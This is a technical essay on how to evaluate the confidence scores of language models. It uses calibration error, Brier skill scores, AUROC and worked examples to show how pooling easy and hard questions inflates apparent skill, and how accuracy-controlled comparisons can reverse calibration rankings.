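Companies that let a model act on its own can use confidence to decide which answers go to a human reviewer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested eight methods for this on a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Nearly all of the 10,705 test questions came from SQuAD, in which a given passage contains the answer, and the model got 81% right. For each method, Alves and Vermeersch looked for the confidence threshold above which at least 95% of the answers were correct, and counted how many answers a company could accept without review.

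Five of the methods show the pattern. The confidence head is a linear classifier that takes the model's final internal state as input. The typed-decision model is a separate model that returns a probability without writing any text. The judge is the same Gemma model, called a second time.

| Method | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Brier after Platt scaling | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
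|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Self-stated score | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

The confidence head has the worst ECE of the five but is by far the most useful. The self-stated score ties for the best ECE, but it is useless here because no threshold on it isolates a group of answers that is 95% correct. The model used only eight different values across the whole test, mostly near its overall accuracy.

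These results are also a reason not to rely on the Brier skill score alone. A constant forecast at the base rate has a Brier score of 0.16 on this test, the same as the confidence head before scaling, so the head's skill score is about zero. Its large calibration error cancels out its high resolution. The calibration error is easy to fix, and after Platt scaling the head has the best Brier score of all eight methods. Resolution is much harder to improve, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the answers can make a method better at ranking them. A developer who can recalibrate should therefore look at resolution first.

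The head had an advantage because Alves and Vermeersch trained it on graded answers from the same two datasets. On six other question sets, where the model was right 65% of the time, the head could accept only 20.7% of answers while keeping 95% accuracy among those accepted. The other methods could accept 0.4% or less. A 2-billion-parameter model may also be unusually bad at stating its confidence, so the last row of the table should not be taken as representative of larger models.

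Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may also help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate each task for effort, ability and other qualities as well as confidence. The best of these ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average. Picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results somewhat overstates this advantage.

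### Forecasts of real events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports the most striking negative skill scores for language models. Nel built a benchmark, KalshiBench, from yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Kalshi, which cover sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved after 1 October 2025, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. The answer was "yes" to 40% of the questions, so a forecaster who always said 40% would have had a Brier score of about 0.24.

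Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base-rate forecast, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.057. The other four models' skill scores ranged from −0.41 to −0.80, and Nel concluded that their estimates were worse than uninformed guessing.

There is reason to doubt that conclusion. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore give a number below 50. The published tables show how often that happened:

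| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Skill | Answers of "no" | Numbers below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.06 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | −0.41 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | −0.44 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | −0.45 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | −0.80 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event did not happen, Nel's scoring treated a good forecast as a terrible one. A rough calculation from the published averages, treating its numbers as confidence in its own answers, gives a Brier score of about 0.25 and a skill close to zero.

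The other three models seem to have made the same mistake on many questions. The only model with positive skill is also the only one that mostly followed the instruction. The results still support the more modest finding that, in late 2025, a leading model with an accuracy of 69% was barely better at forecasting than someone who said 40% every time, and GPT-5.2 was probably no better than that person.

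### Skill scores near certainty

The Brier skill score divides by the uncertainty, which is very small when nearly every answer is right. Small errors then have large effects. For a model that gives the same confidence q to every answer, resolution is zero and the formula becomes

Brier skill score = −(q − a)² ÷ a(1 − a)

A model that is right 99% of the time and always gives 95% confidence has a skill of −0.0016 ÷ 0.0099 = −0.16. The same four-point gap lowers the skill of a model with 50% accuracy by only 0.006, about 25 times less. A slightly underconfident model can therefore look like a poor forecaster on a very easy test.

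ECE and skill rank two of the results for code in opposite order. Gros and Devanbu also scored GPT-4o's raw probability for every token, a word or fragment of a word. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, only about 2% of the tokens needed changing, ECE was 0.04 and skill was −0.35. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, about 28% of tokens needed changing, ECE was 0.23 and skill was −0.25. The token probabilities had much larger errors on the harder problems, but skill divides the error by the uncertainty, which was also much larger there.

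A single answer can also change the skill score from positive to negative. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 99 questions and 50% to one, and gets exactly one of the hundred wrong. If the wrong answer is the one with 50% confidence, the skill is 0.74. If it is any of the others, the skill is −0.25. If the model gets nothing wrong, the uncertainty is zero, so the skill score is undefined. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that the score is unstable on small samples and that rarer events need larger ones, which matters for easy tests because wrong answers are rare on them.

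The working group adds that the Brier score is strictly proper but the Brier skill score is not, because the outcomes affect its denominator as well as its numerator. Samples with fewer errors have a smaller denominator and so carry more weight, which means a model that is usually right can raise its score a little by slightly overstating its confidence. With 1,000 questions and 93% accuracy, the best exaggeration is about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter. The incentive to exaggerate grows as the number of wrong answers falls.

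Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that forecasters should treat skill scores with caution and that raw scores are often more useful. One reason is that skill scores are biased. Suppose two equally good forecasters predict a quantity such as temperature and are scored by squared error. The skill of one against the other should be zero, but its expected value is −2 ÷ (n − 2) for n forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. A simulation with Brier scores also showed a bias. The bias comes from dividing by a noisy reference score, so Wheatcroft suggests using the difference between the two scores, which is unbiased.

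Wheatcroft also objects that a skill of 1 cannot be reached, since even the best possible weather forecaster cannot know each outcome in advance. This matters less for language models, because a model could in principle recognize all of its own wrong answers. The bias is a problem on small tests but a minor one on tests with thousands of questions and many wrong answers.

### The item mix still matters

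Skill scores do not fully correct for easy items, because adding easy questions to a test changes the scores. In the following table, the example model behaves the same way throughout, and only the share of easy questions changes.

| Share of easy questions | Brier score | Base-rate forecast | Difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4000 | 0.2400 | −0.1600 | −0.67 |
| 50% | 0.2050 | 0.2120 | 0.0070 | 0.03 |
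| 90% | 0.0489 | 0.0642 | 0.0153 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.0138 | 0.0156 | 0.0018 | 0.12 |

On hard questions alone, the model is much worse than a constant forecast of 40%. Its skill becomes positive once easy questions make up about 46% of the test, is highest at around 90%, and then falls back towards zero. The model has no positive skill on either group alone, so the 0.24 comes entirely from pooling the two. Wheatcroft's plain difference removes the bias, but it also goes from negative to positive and back towards zero as the share of easy questions grows, so it still depends on the mix.

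Skill is still better than ECE and the raw Brier score because it stops rising as a developer adds easy questions, while the other two keep falling. But a reader who sees only a skill of 0.12 on one test cannot tell whether it comes from a mediocre model or from a test where 99% of the questions are easy.

### Which reference is fair

Finley's skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. It is −0.86 against always saying "no tornado". *Finley Tornados*, a worked example on the website of the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, reports a 36% improvement over random chance, meaning a forecaster who issues as many tornado warnings as Finley but places them at random. The group considers chance a poor reference in most cases and prefers the long-term average or the most recent observation.

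For a language model, the equivalent of chance would be a forecast of 50% on every question. Measured against that, the model in the example has a skill of 0.80, most of which comes from the easy questions. A better and stricter reference is a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on the test.

Nobody knows a model's accuracy on a test until the test is over, though, so the reference forecast uses information that the model lacked. This hardly matters in KalshiBench. The answer was "yes" for 42.3% of the 1,531 questions in the full collection, and using that figure instead of 40% barely changes the scores. It matters more when a test differs from earlier ones. Suppose the model in the example had been right 80% of the time on previous tests, and a developer used 80% as the reference. The model's skill score would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 only because the new test was easier than the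 old ones.

Another problem is that a model's own answers determine its accuracy, and therefore the base-rate forecast it is compared with, whereas weather forecasters cannot change how often it rains. Suppose the model in the example answered 100 of the easy questions wrong on purpose and gave those answers 0% confidence. Its accuracy would drop to 83.2%, but its skill would rise from 0.24 to 0.66. A developer is unlikely to do this deliberately, but the example shows that a less accurate model can earn a higher skill score by making mistakes it can easily recognize.

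The base rate may also be too weak a baseline. Alves and Vermeersch trained small classifiers on only the text of the passage, the question and the answer. After Platt scaling, these had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the model's self-stated score and 0.16 for the constant forecast. The self-stated score therefore has slightly positive skill against the base rate but a skill of about −0.5 against the classifiers. The classifiers needed tens of thousands of graded answers for training, so they are much harder to produce than a constant forecast. Still, they show that a model's self-stated score can beat the base rate and yet predict the model's mistakes less well than a classifier that uses only the text.

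Even with a fair reference forecast for every question, the near-certain questions would have little influence on the average. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% on the coin flips, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better score because perfect knowledge of the rare events lowers the average score on those questions by at most 0.0475. If the rare events are a model's mistakes on questions it almost always gets right, an average over the whole test gives little credit for catching them, even where those are the mistakes a user most needs to hear about.

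## Why skill appears when easy and hard groups are pooled

The model in the 1,000-question example has a Brier skill score of 0.24, although it has no positive skill on either the easy or the hard questions. The score comes from pooling, which means computing one score over groups with different base rates.

Meteorologists ran into the same puzzle when they pooled forecasts from places with different climates. Thomas Hamill had published a score for five-day wind forecasts that was much better than experience suggested. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) traced such results to pooling and explained the effect with an imaginary planet.

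### Two islands with unpredictable weather

The planet has one ocean and two small islands. Forecasters can know each island's climate, but they cannot predict the weather on either one. Daily maximum temperatures are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on both islands, with mean α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The forecasts are about whether the temperature will be above zero.

For each day, Hamill and Juras drew 100 random temperatures from the island's own distribution and used the share above zero as the forecast probability. They simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. The draws had no connection with that day's actual temperature, so the forecasts' skill should always be zero. The measured skill was zero when the two climates were identical, but it rose steadily as the difference between them grew.

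When α = 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on island 1 and 16% of days on island 2. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities. On each island the Brier score is 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13, the same as that island's base-rate forecast, so skill is zero. Over both islands, the temperature is above zero on half of all days. The pooled reference forecast is therefore 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, and the pooled skill is 1 − 0.1335 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.47.

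Pooling the islands also raises AUROC. Within one island every forecast is the same, so all pairs tie and AUROC is 0.50. In the pooled data, a day with the event comes from island 1 with probability 0.84, and a day without it comes from island 2 with probability 0.84. The day with the event therefore has the higher forecast in 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 71% of pairs, and the two days tie in another 27%. With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.84.

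If p is the event's probability on island 1, the pooled AUROC is simply p and the pooled skill is (2p − 1)²:

| α | Event probability, islands 1 and 2 | Pooled Brier skill | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84%, 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98%, 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The skill comes from the choice of reference, which is a forecaster who says 50% every day without knowing which island the forecast is for. Anyone who knows the island will easily beat that forecaster. In Murphy's decomposition, the forecasts being scored are perfectly reliable, and all of their resolution comes from telling the islands apart.

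Pooling gives forecasts with real skill a similar boost, which makes good and mediocre forecasters harder to distinguish. At α = 2, a forecaster who knows only the climates has a pooled skill of 0.91 and a perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, so any real ability to predict the weather can add at most 0.09.

### Why some groups count for more

Pooling also gives some groups more weight than their size suggests. In Hamill and Juras's second example, the event is a temperature above 2, and both islands have a mean of zero. Forecasts are again random on island 1, but on island 2 they have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. Hamill and Juras then increased the standard deviation on island 2 (β) from 1 to 3, which made the event more common there but left the correlation unchanged.

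They reported the results with the equitable threat score, which meteorologists use for yes-or-no forecasts. The score is the number of correctly forecast events (hits) divided by the number of cases in which the event happened or was forecast, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both numbers. Random forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

| β | Event frequency, islands 1 and 2 | Score, island 1 | Score, island 2 | Average of the two | Pooled score |
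|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3%, 2.9% | −0.002 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 2.3%, 26.0% | −0.002 | 0.533 | 0.265 | 0.499 |

When the event is about equally common on both islands, the pooled score is close to the average. When β is 3, more than 98% of the correctly forecast events are on island 2, so the useless forecasts on island 1 hardly affect the pooled score. Pooling would have lowered the score if the good forecasts had been on the island where the event was rare. Hamill and Juras say that in their experience overestimates are more common.

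In the Brier skill score, a group's weight depends on its uncertainty, a(1 − a), as well as its size. Hamill and Juras's slides for *Measuring forecast skill* isolate this effect with an example. A forecaster gives a 5% chance of heavy rain at each of two places, and both stay dry. Heavy rain normally has a 5% chance at the first place and a 25% chance at the second, so the skill scores are 0 and 0.96. Their average is 0.48, but the combined score is 0.92, even though each forecast is compared with the right local base rate. The combined score is higher because the reference forecast's squared error is 0.0025 at the first place and 0.0625 at the second, which gives the second place 25 times as much weight.

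The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras took 25 years of January and February precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States and scored whether at least 5 mm would fall in a day. Pooling all locations in one table gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. Most locations scored far lower, and the high scores were mainly in the southeast and along the west coast, where such precipitation was more common. When Hamill and Juras sorted locations into six groups by how often the event occurred, scored each group separately and averaged the results weighted by group size, the score fell to about 0.28. The forecasts had skill, but pooling inflated the score by about 50%.

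### Two corrected formulas

Hamill and Juras propose two ways to correct the Brier skill score. Let w be a group's share of all forecasts and a its base rate. The first formula keeps the overall Brier score but compares it with a reference that knows each group's base rate:

skill with group references = 1 − Brier ÷ sum of w·a(1 − a)

The second calculates the skill in each group and then averages:

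average of group skills = sum of w × (1 − group's Brier ÷ a(1 − a))

For AUROC, they likewise average the values computed within each group, weighted by group size. All of these corrected scores show no skill on the two islands in the first example.

The formulas treat unequal groups differently. The first removes the false skill but still gives more weight to groups with high uncertainty, as Hamill and Juras point out. An example from Paleka and colleagues, with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance, shows how much this matters. One forecaster is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the coin flips, while the other has some skill on the coin flips but none on the rare events.

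| Score | Perfect on rare events | Better on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Pooled skill | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Skill with group references | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of group skills | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With group references, the coin flips make up half of the questions but get 84% of the weight, because 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0475) = 0.84. Averaging the group skills gives each half equal weight and reverses the ranking. Either ranking can be appropriate, depending on the goal. The second forecaster suits someone who wants the smallest average squared error, and the first suits someone who needs warnings of rare events.

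### The corrected scores for the 1,000 questions

In the 1,000-question example, the uncertainty is 0.0099 in the easy group and 0.24 in the hard group. A reference forecast that uses each group's own base rate has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.0329, about half the 0.0642 of a forecast that uses the pooled base rate. The model's Brier score is 0.0489, so its skill against the group reference is 1 − 0.0489 ÷ 0.0329 = −0.49.

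The model's skill is 0 on the easy questions and 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.24 = −0.67 on the hard ones, so the average of group skills is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.67) = −0.07. The same answers have now received skill scores of 0.24, −0.49 and −0.07.

Changing the share of easy questions shows how the three scores behave:

| Share of easy questions | Pooled skill | Skill with group references | Average of group skills | Pooled AUROC |
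|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | −0.64 | −0.33 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.24 | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.69 |

Both corrections remove the false skill at every mix of easy and hard questions. But easy questions still dilute the result, especially in the average, which weights hard questions by their share of the total. A score of −0.07 looks like a trivial problem, even though the model's skill on hard questions is −0.67 in every row.

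The average is also sensitive to small errors on easy questions, because it gives 90% of its weight to the group where skill is least stable. If the model had given 95% confidence on the easy questions instead of 99%, the average would have fallen from −0.07 to −0.21. The score with group references would have fallen only from −0.49 to −0.53.

Hamill and Juras prefer to analyze groups separately and suggest an average only for people who need a single number. Small groups are a problem for both approaches because their scores are noisy, and one extreme value can distort the average. If a researcher estimates a group's base rate from the same few answers, the reference fits those answers too well and the forecaster looks less skilful than it is.

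They also recommend scoring the base-rate forecasts first, as a check. In the example, these forecasts replace the model's confidence with 99% on every easy question and 40% on every hard one. They use only each group's accuracy, yet their pooled skill is 0.49, twice the model's own score. A label of "easy" or "hard" would therefore predict correctness better than the model's confidence does.

### Pooled AUROC

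The model's pooled AUROC is 0.91, although it gives the same confidence to every answer within a group and therefore has an AUROC of 0.50 in each. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a formula that explains the difference. They divide the pairs of correct and wrong answers into those from the same question and those from different questions. The same split works for groups of questions:

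pooled AUROC = share of pairs within groups × AUROC for those pairs + share of pairs across groups × AUROC for those pairs

In the example, 84% of the pairs combine an easy question with a hard one, and in 99% of those pairs the correct answer is to the easy question and has the higher confidence. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.99 = 0.91. The AUROC would be the same if the model's confidence on hard questions were 98% instead of 80%.

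Zhou and colleagues tested five open models on competition mathematics and on science questions from GPQA. They sampled many responses to each question and measured certainty from the models' token probabilities. One measure, the logit gap, compares the most probable next token with the twentieth most probable and averages the difference over the response. Its AUROC was 0.801 for pairs from different questions but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because 99% of pairs came from different questions. Despite this high pooled score, the logit gap was barely useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

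Questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong explain part of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well a model's average certainty ranked the questions by the share of responses it got right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Certainty measured by the logit gap scored 0.740. In about a third of the model-question pairs, the responses were either all correct or all wrong. Without those pairs, the score fell to 0.666, compared with 0.615 for ranking responses to the same question. The remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

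### A predictor that ignores the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a predictor that uses only each question's difficulty. They created 100,000 questions, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each. The predictor gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, equal to that question's success probability.

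| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only each question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Says 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Says 0% or 100% at random, according to difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An AUROC of 0.83 would be a good result for many real confidence methods, and the Brier score corresponds to a skill of about 0.33. But the predictor assigns the same confidence to conflicting answers to the same question, so a user can't use it to choose between them. Even the random predictor in the last row has an AUROC well above chance, because it assigns 100% confidence more often on easy questions.

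This case is artificial, but Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness in real methods. They tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, and most of the methods were poor at giving different scores to answers with different meanings.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version with two kinds of question. A model is right 95% of the time on one kind and 5% on the other, and it always reports that accuracy as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the two kinds are equally common, the formulas used for the islands give a pooled skill of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.95. The model's confidence still cannot help it choose between two answers to the same question.

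That ability matters in practice, because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take a vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave more weight to answers with higher confidence and measured how much sampling this saved compared with an ordinary majority vote. They tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. The table gives the saving when the weighted vote used ten answers, and the share of same-question pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence:

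| Source of confidence | Saving | Correct order, same question | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the response | 31% | 59% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 30% | 56% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Model states 0 or 1 | 10% | 52% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The ECE and Brier scores were calculated after temperature scaling. The method with the best ECE saved the least, and the methods rank in the same order by savings as by same-question results. Although this covers only four methods, it is good evidence that pooled scores are a poor guide to choosing among answers.

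### The same effect in people

Psychologists found this problem in studies of metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes an extreme case in which half the trials show an invisible image and half show an obvious one. People guess on the invisible images and are right half the time, and they are always right on the obvious ones, so their overall accuracy is 75%. Just reporting low confidence for invisible images and high confidence for obvious ones would give them an AUROC of 0.83.

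Rahnev and Fleming then reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. The software kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The AUROC of people's confidence rose by 0.034 when the analysis included trials at all contrast levels instead of only the most frequent level. Four other measures of metacognition also rose, although people's ability to do the task did not differ significantly between the two sets of trials. The increase is much smaller than in the invented examples because the contrast levels were fairly similar.

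*Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) warns that mixing easy and hard trials may raise some people's scores more than others', which would make comparisons between them unfair. For example, patients whose concentration fluctuates more could end up with a wider mix of easy and hard trials than healthy volunteers, and so get a larger boost. Language models can also differ in this way, even when they answer the same questions, because a question that is easy for one may be hard for another.

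### When recognizing hard questions is self-knowledge

A good objection to all these corrections is that nobody tells a language model which questions it will find hard, whereas a forecaster on the islands knows where each forecast applies. If the model works that out for itself, perhaps it deserves credit for doing so.

In their slides, Hamill and Juras consider a similar objection, that a pooled score is correct as long as the reader understands which reference it uses. They reply that people can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because differences in climate act as a hidden variable and lead to false conclusions about skill. That reply is convincing for weather forecasts, where everyone knows the location, but whether it is convincing for language models depends on what an outsider could have known.

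Suppose the 900 easy questions in the example are primary-school arithmetic and the 100 hard ones are about obscure medieval charters. The two groups are obviously different, so the reference forecast should distinguish them too, and against that reference the model's skill is −0.49. Now suppose all 1,000 questions are similar-looking trivia and only the model's lower confidence identifies the hard ones. The ordinary base-rate forecast is then a fair reference, and the skill of 0.24 reflects real self-knowledge. Splitting these questions by the model's own results would unfairly remove that skill. If the split put all the correct answers in one group and all the wrong ones in another, no model could show any skill within either group.

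In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (1986), the psychologists Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues compared students' own feeling of knowing an answer with how difficult the question was for people in general. A student's feeling shows what the psychologists call privileged access only if it contains information that the question's general difficulty does not.

Much of language models' apparent self-knowledge can be reproduced from the question alone, without looking inside the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. The classifier's only input was a representation of the question from a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which contains very little knowledge of the world.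 Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions. The classifier could use simple clues, such as the subject of a question or whether it offered only two possible answers.

The question-only classifier scored highest, 0.83, on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. A classifier that used Llama's internal state reached 0.89 there, so only about 0.06 can count as the model's own contribution. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training data, the question-only classifier fell to 0.58 and the one using Llama's internal state fell to 0.70, which doubled the gap to about 0.13. Llama's internal state therefore did contain information beyond the question, but the test on familiar subjects understated it.

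Other large models can also predict a model's mistakes. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model, which makes this comparison weak evidence. But when the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did, which is harder to explain if Llama has much private information about its own errors.

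*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why comparing classifiers that use a model's own internal state with classifiers that use another model's may miss real self-knowledge. Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The paper's three main test models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, matched in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A classifier can therefore predict one model's mistakes from another's internal state, because signs that one model will be wrong also suggest that the other will be. On complete test sets, classifiers that used another model's internal state usually did about as well as those that used the model's own.

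Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Using the model's own internal state now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This suggests that models have some private information about which facts they know, but that it is a small part of what pooled scores measure. They found the same overall pattern with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. However, the classifiers saw only the question, so the result may not apply to confidence given after an answer.

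Knowing which questions are hard can be enough to decide where to use computing time, even if an outsider could have known it too. Zhou and colleagues sampled more responses for questions where the model's certainty in the first 1,000 tokens of each response was low. Compared with always sampling 256 responses and taking a majority vote, this cut generated tokens by 82%, while accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Weighting the votes by certainty near the end of each response, where the information about individual answers was stronger, then raised accuracy to 79.5%.

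## Comparing models that answer different shares correctly

A stronger model finds more questions easy, so two models given the same test face different mixes of easy and hard items. Suppose the weaker model finds 900 of the test's 1,000 questions easy and the stronger model finds 950 easy, but the two models match in confidence and accuracy on the questions each finds easy, and also on those each finds hard. The stronger model has an ECE of 0.02 and the weaker one 0.04, although both are overconfident by 40 points on the questions they find hard.

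Yang and colleagues derive the size of this effect for two models that differ only in accuracy, a. Both have the same average confidence on their correct answers, μ₁, and the same average confidence on their wrong answers, μ₀. If they are overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

Suppose two models both average 95% confidence on their correct answers and 85% on their wrong ones. If ECE is computed with a single bin, it is 0.31 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.13 for one that is right 80% of the time.

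Real models differ in more than accuracy, so Yang and colleagues also measured eight pairs of open models. Three pairs consist of a small and a large model from the same family: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The other five consist of one model in two settings: Qwen3 in three sizes, with and without a chain of reasoning, and GPT-OSS in two sizes, with high and low reasoning effort. The questions came from two factual sets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three reasoning sets, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. They measured each model's confidence using a number the model stated, P(True) and self-consistency.

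Across the 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE correlated at −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). Models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger lead in calibration. This could mean that higher accuracy lowers ECE by itself, or that stronger models are better at judging their answers.

### Three ways to equalize accuracy

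To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues propose Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), a set of three controls.

The simplest control keeps only the questions on which the two models had the same outcome, so that both were right or both were wrong. Their accuracy on the remaining questions is then identical:

accuracy = both right ÷ (both right + both wrong)

This kept a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.

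Another control keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers. If the stronger model has accuracy a and the weaker one has accuracy b, the weights are

b ÷ a for each correct answer, (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) for each wrong answer

The weighting makes the stronger model's correct answers count for less and its wrong answers count for more, so that its weighted accuracy equals b. Its ECE and Brier score are then calculated with the same weights.

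The remaining control puts both models' answers to a question into a shared pool. Each model then gives a confidence for every answer in the pool, including the other model's:

shared-pool Brier = sum over pooled answers of (confidence − outcome)² ÷ number of pooled answers

The controls can disagree. These are the ECEs for the stated confidence of the two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, where the small model got 41.4% right and the large one 71.7%:

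| Control | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Same outcomes only | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The large model looks better calibrated without any control and with the shared pool. The small model looks better calibrated after reweighting, and the two are nearly tied on questions where both had the same outcome.

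Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when a control changes which model looks better calibrated. With eight pairs, five question sets and three kinds of confidence, there are 120 comparisons of ECE. The published percentages work out to these numbers of reversals:

| Confidence | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 23 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
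| P(True) | 10 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Self-consistency | 13 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| All | 46 of 120 | 51 of 120 | 43 of 120 |

At least one control reversed the ranking in 86 of the 120 comparisons. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points, but their frequency did not keep rising as the gap grew.

Many of these reversals are between models that were nearly tied, and GPQA Diamond and LiveBench have only about 200 questions each. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled the questions 2,000 times and counted a reversal only if the gaps before and after the control were both clearly different from zero. By this test, 31 of the 120 comparisons reversed. The published tables also appear to contain mistakes, though the five found are too few to change the overall result. In at least these five comparisons, the stronger model has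 exactly the same scores before and after reweighting, although the weights should have lowered its accuracy by 9 to 21 points.

So a raw ECE ranking often depends on the difference in accuracy. It does not follow that the controlled ranking is the right one.

### What the controls do to a calibrated model

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on every answer and gets 80% right, so it is perfectly calibrated. To compare it with a model that is right 60% of the time, a researcher reweights its answers to match that accuracy. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. Weighted accuracy falls to 60% while confidence stays at 80%, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. If the weaker model gives 70% confidence on every answer, it is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting therefore ranks an overconfident model above a perfectly calibrated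 one.

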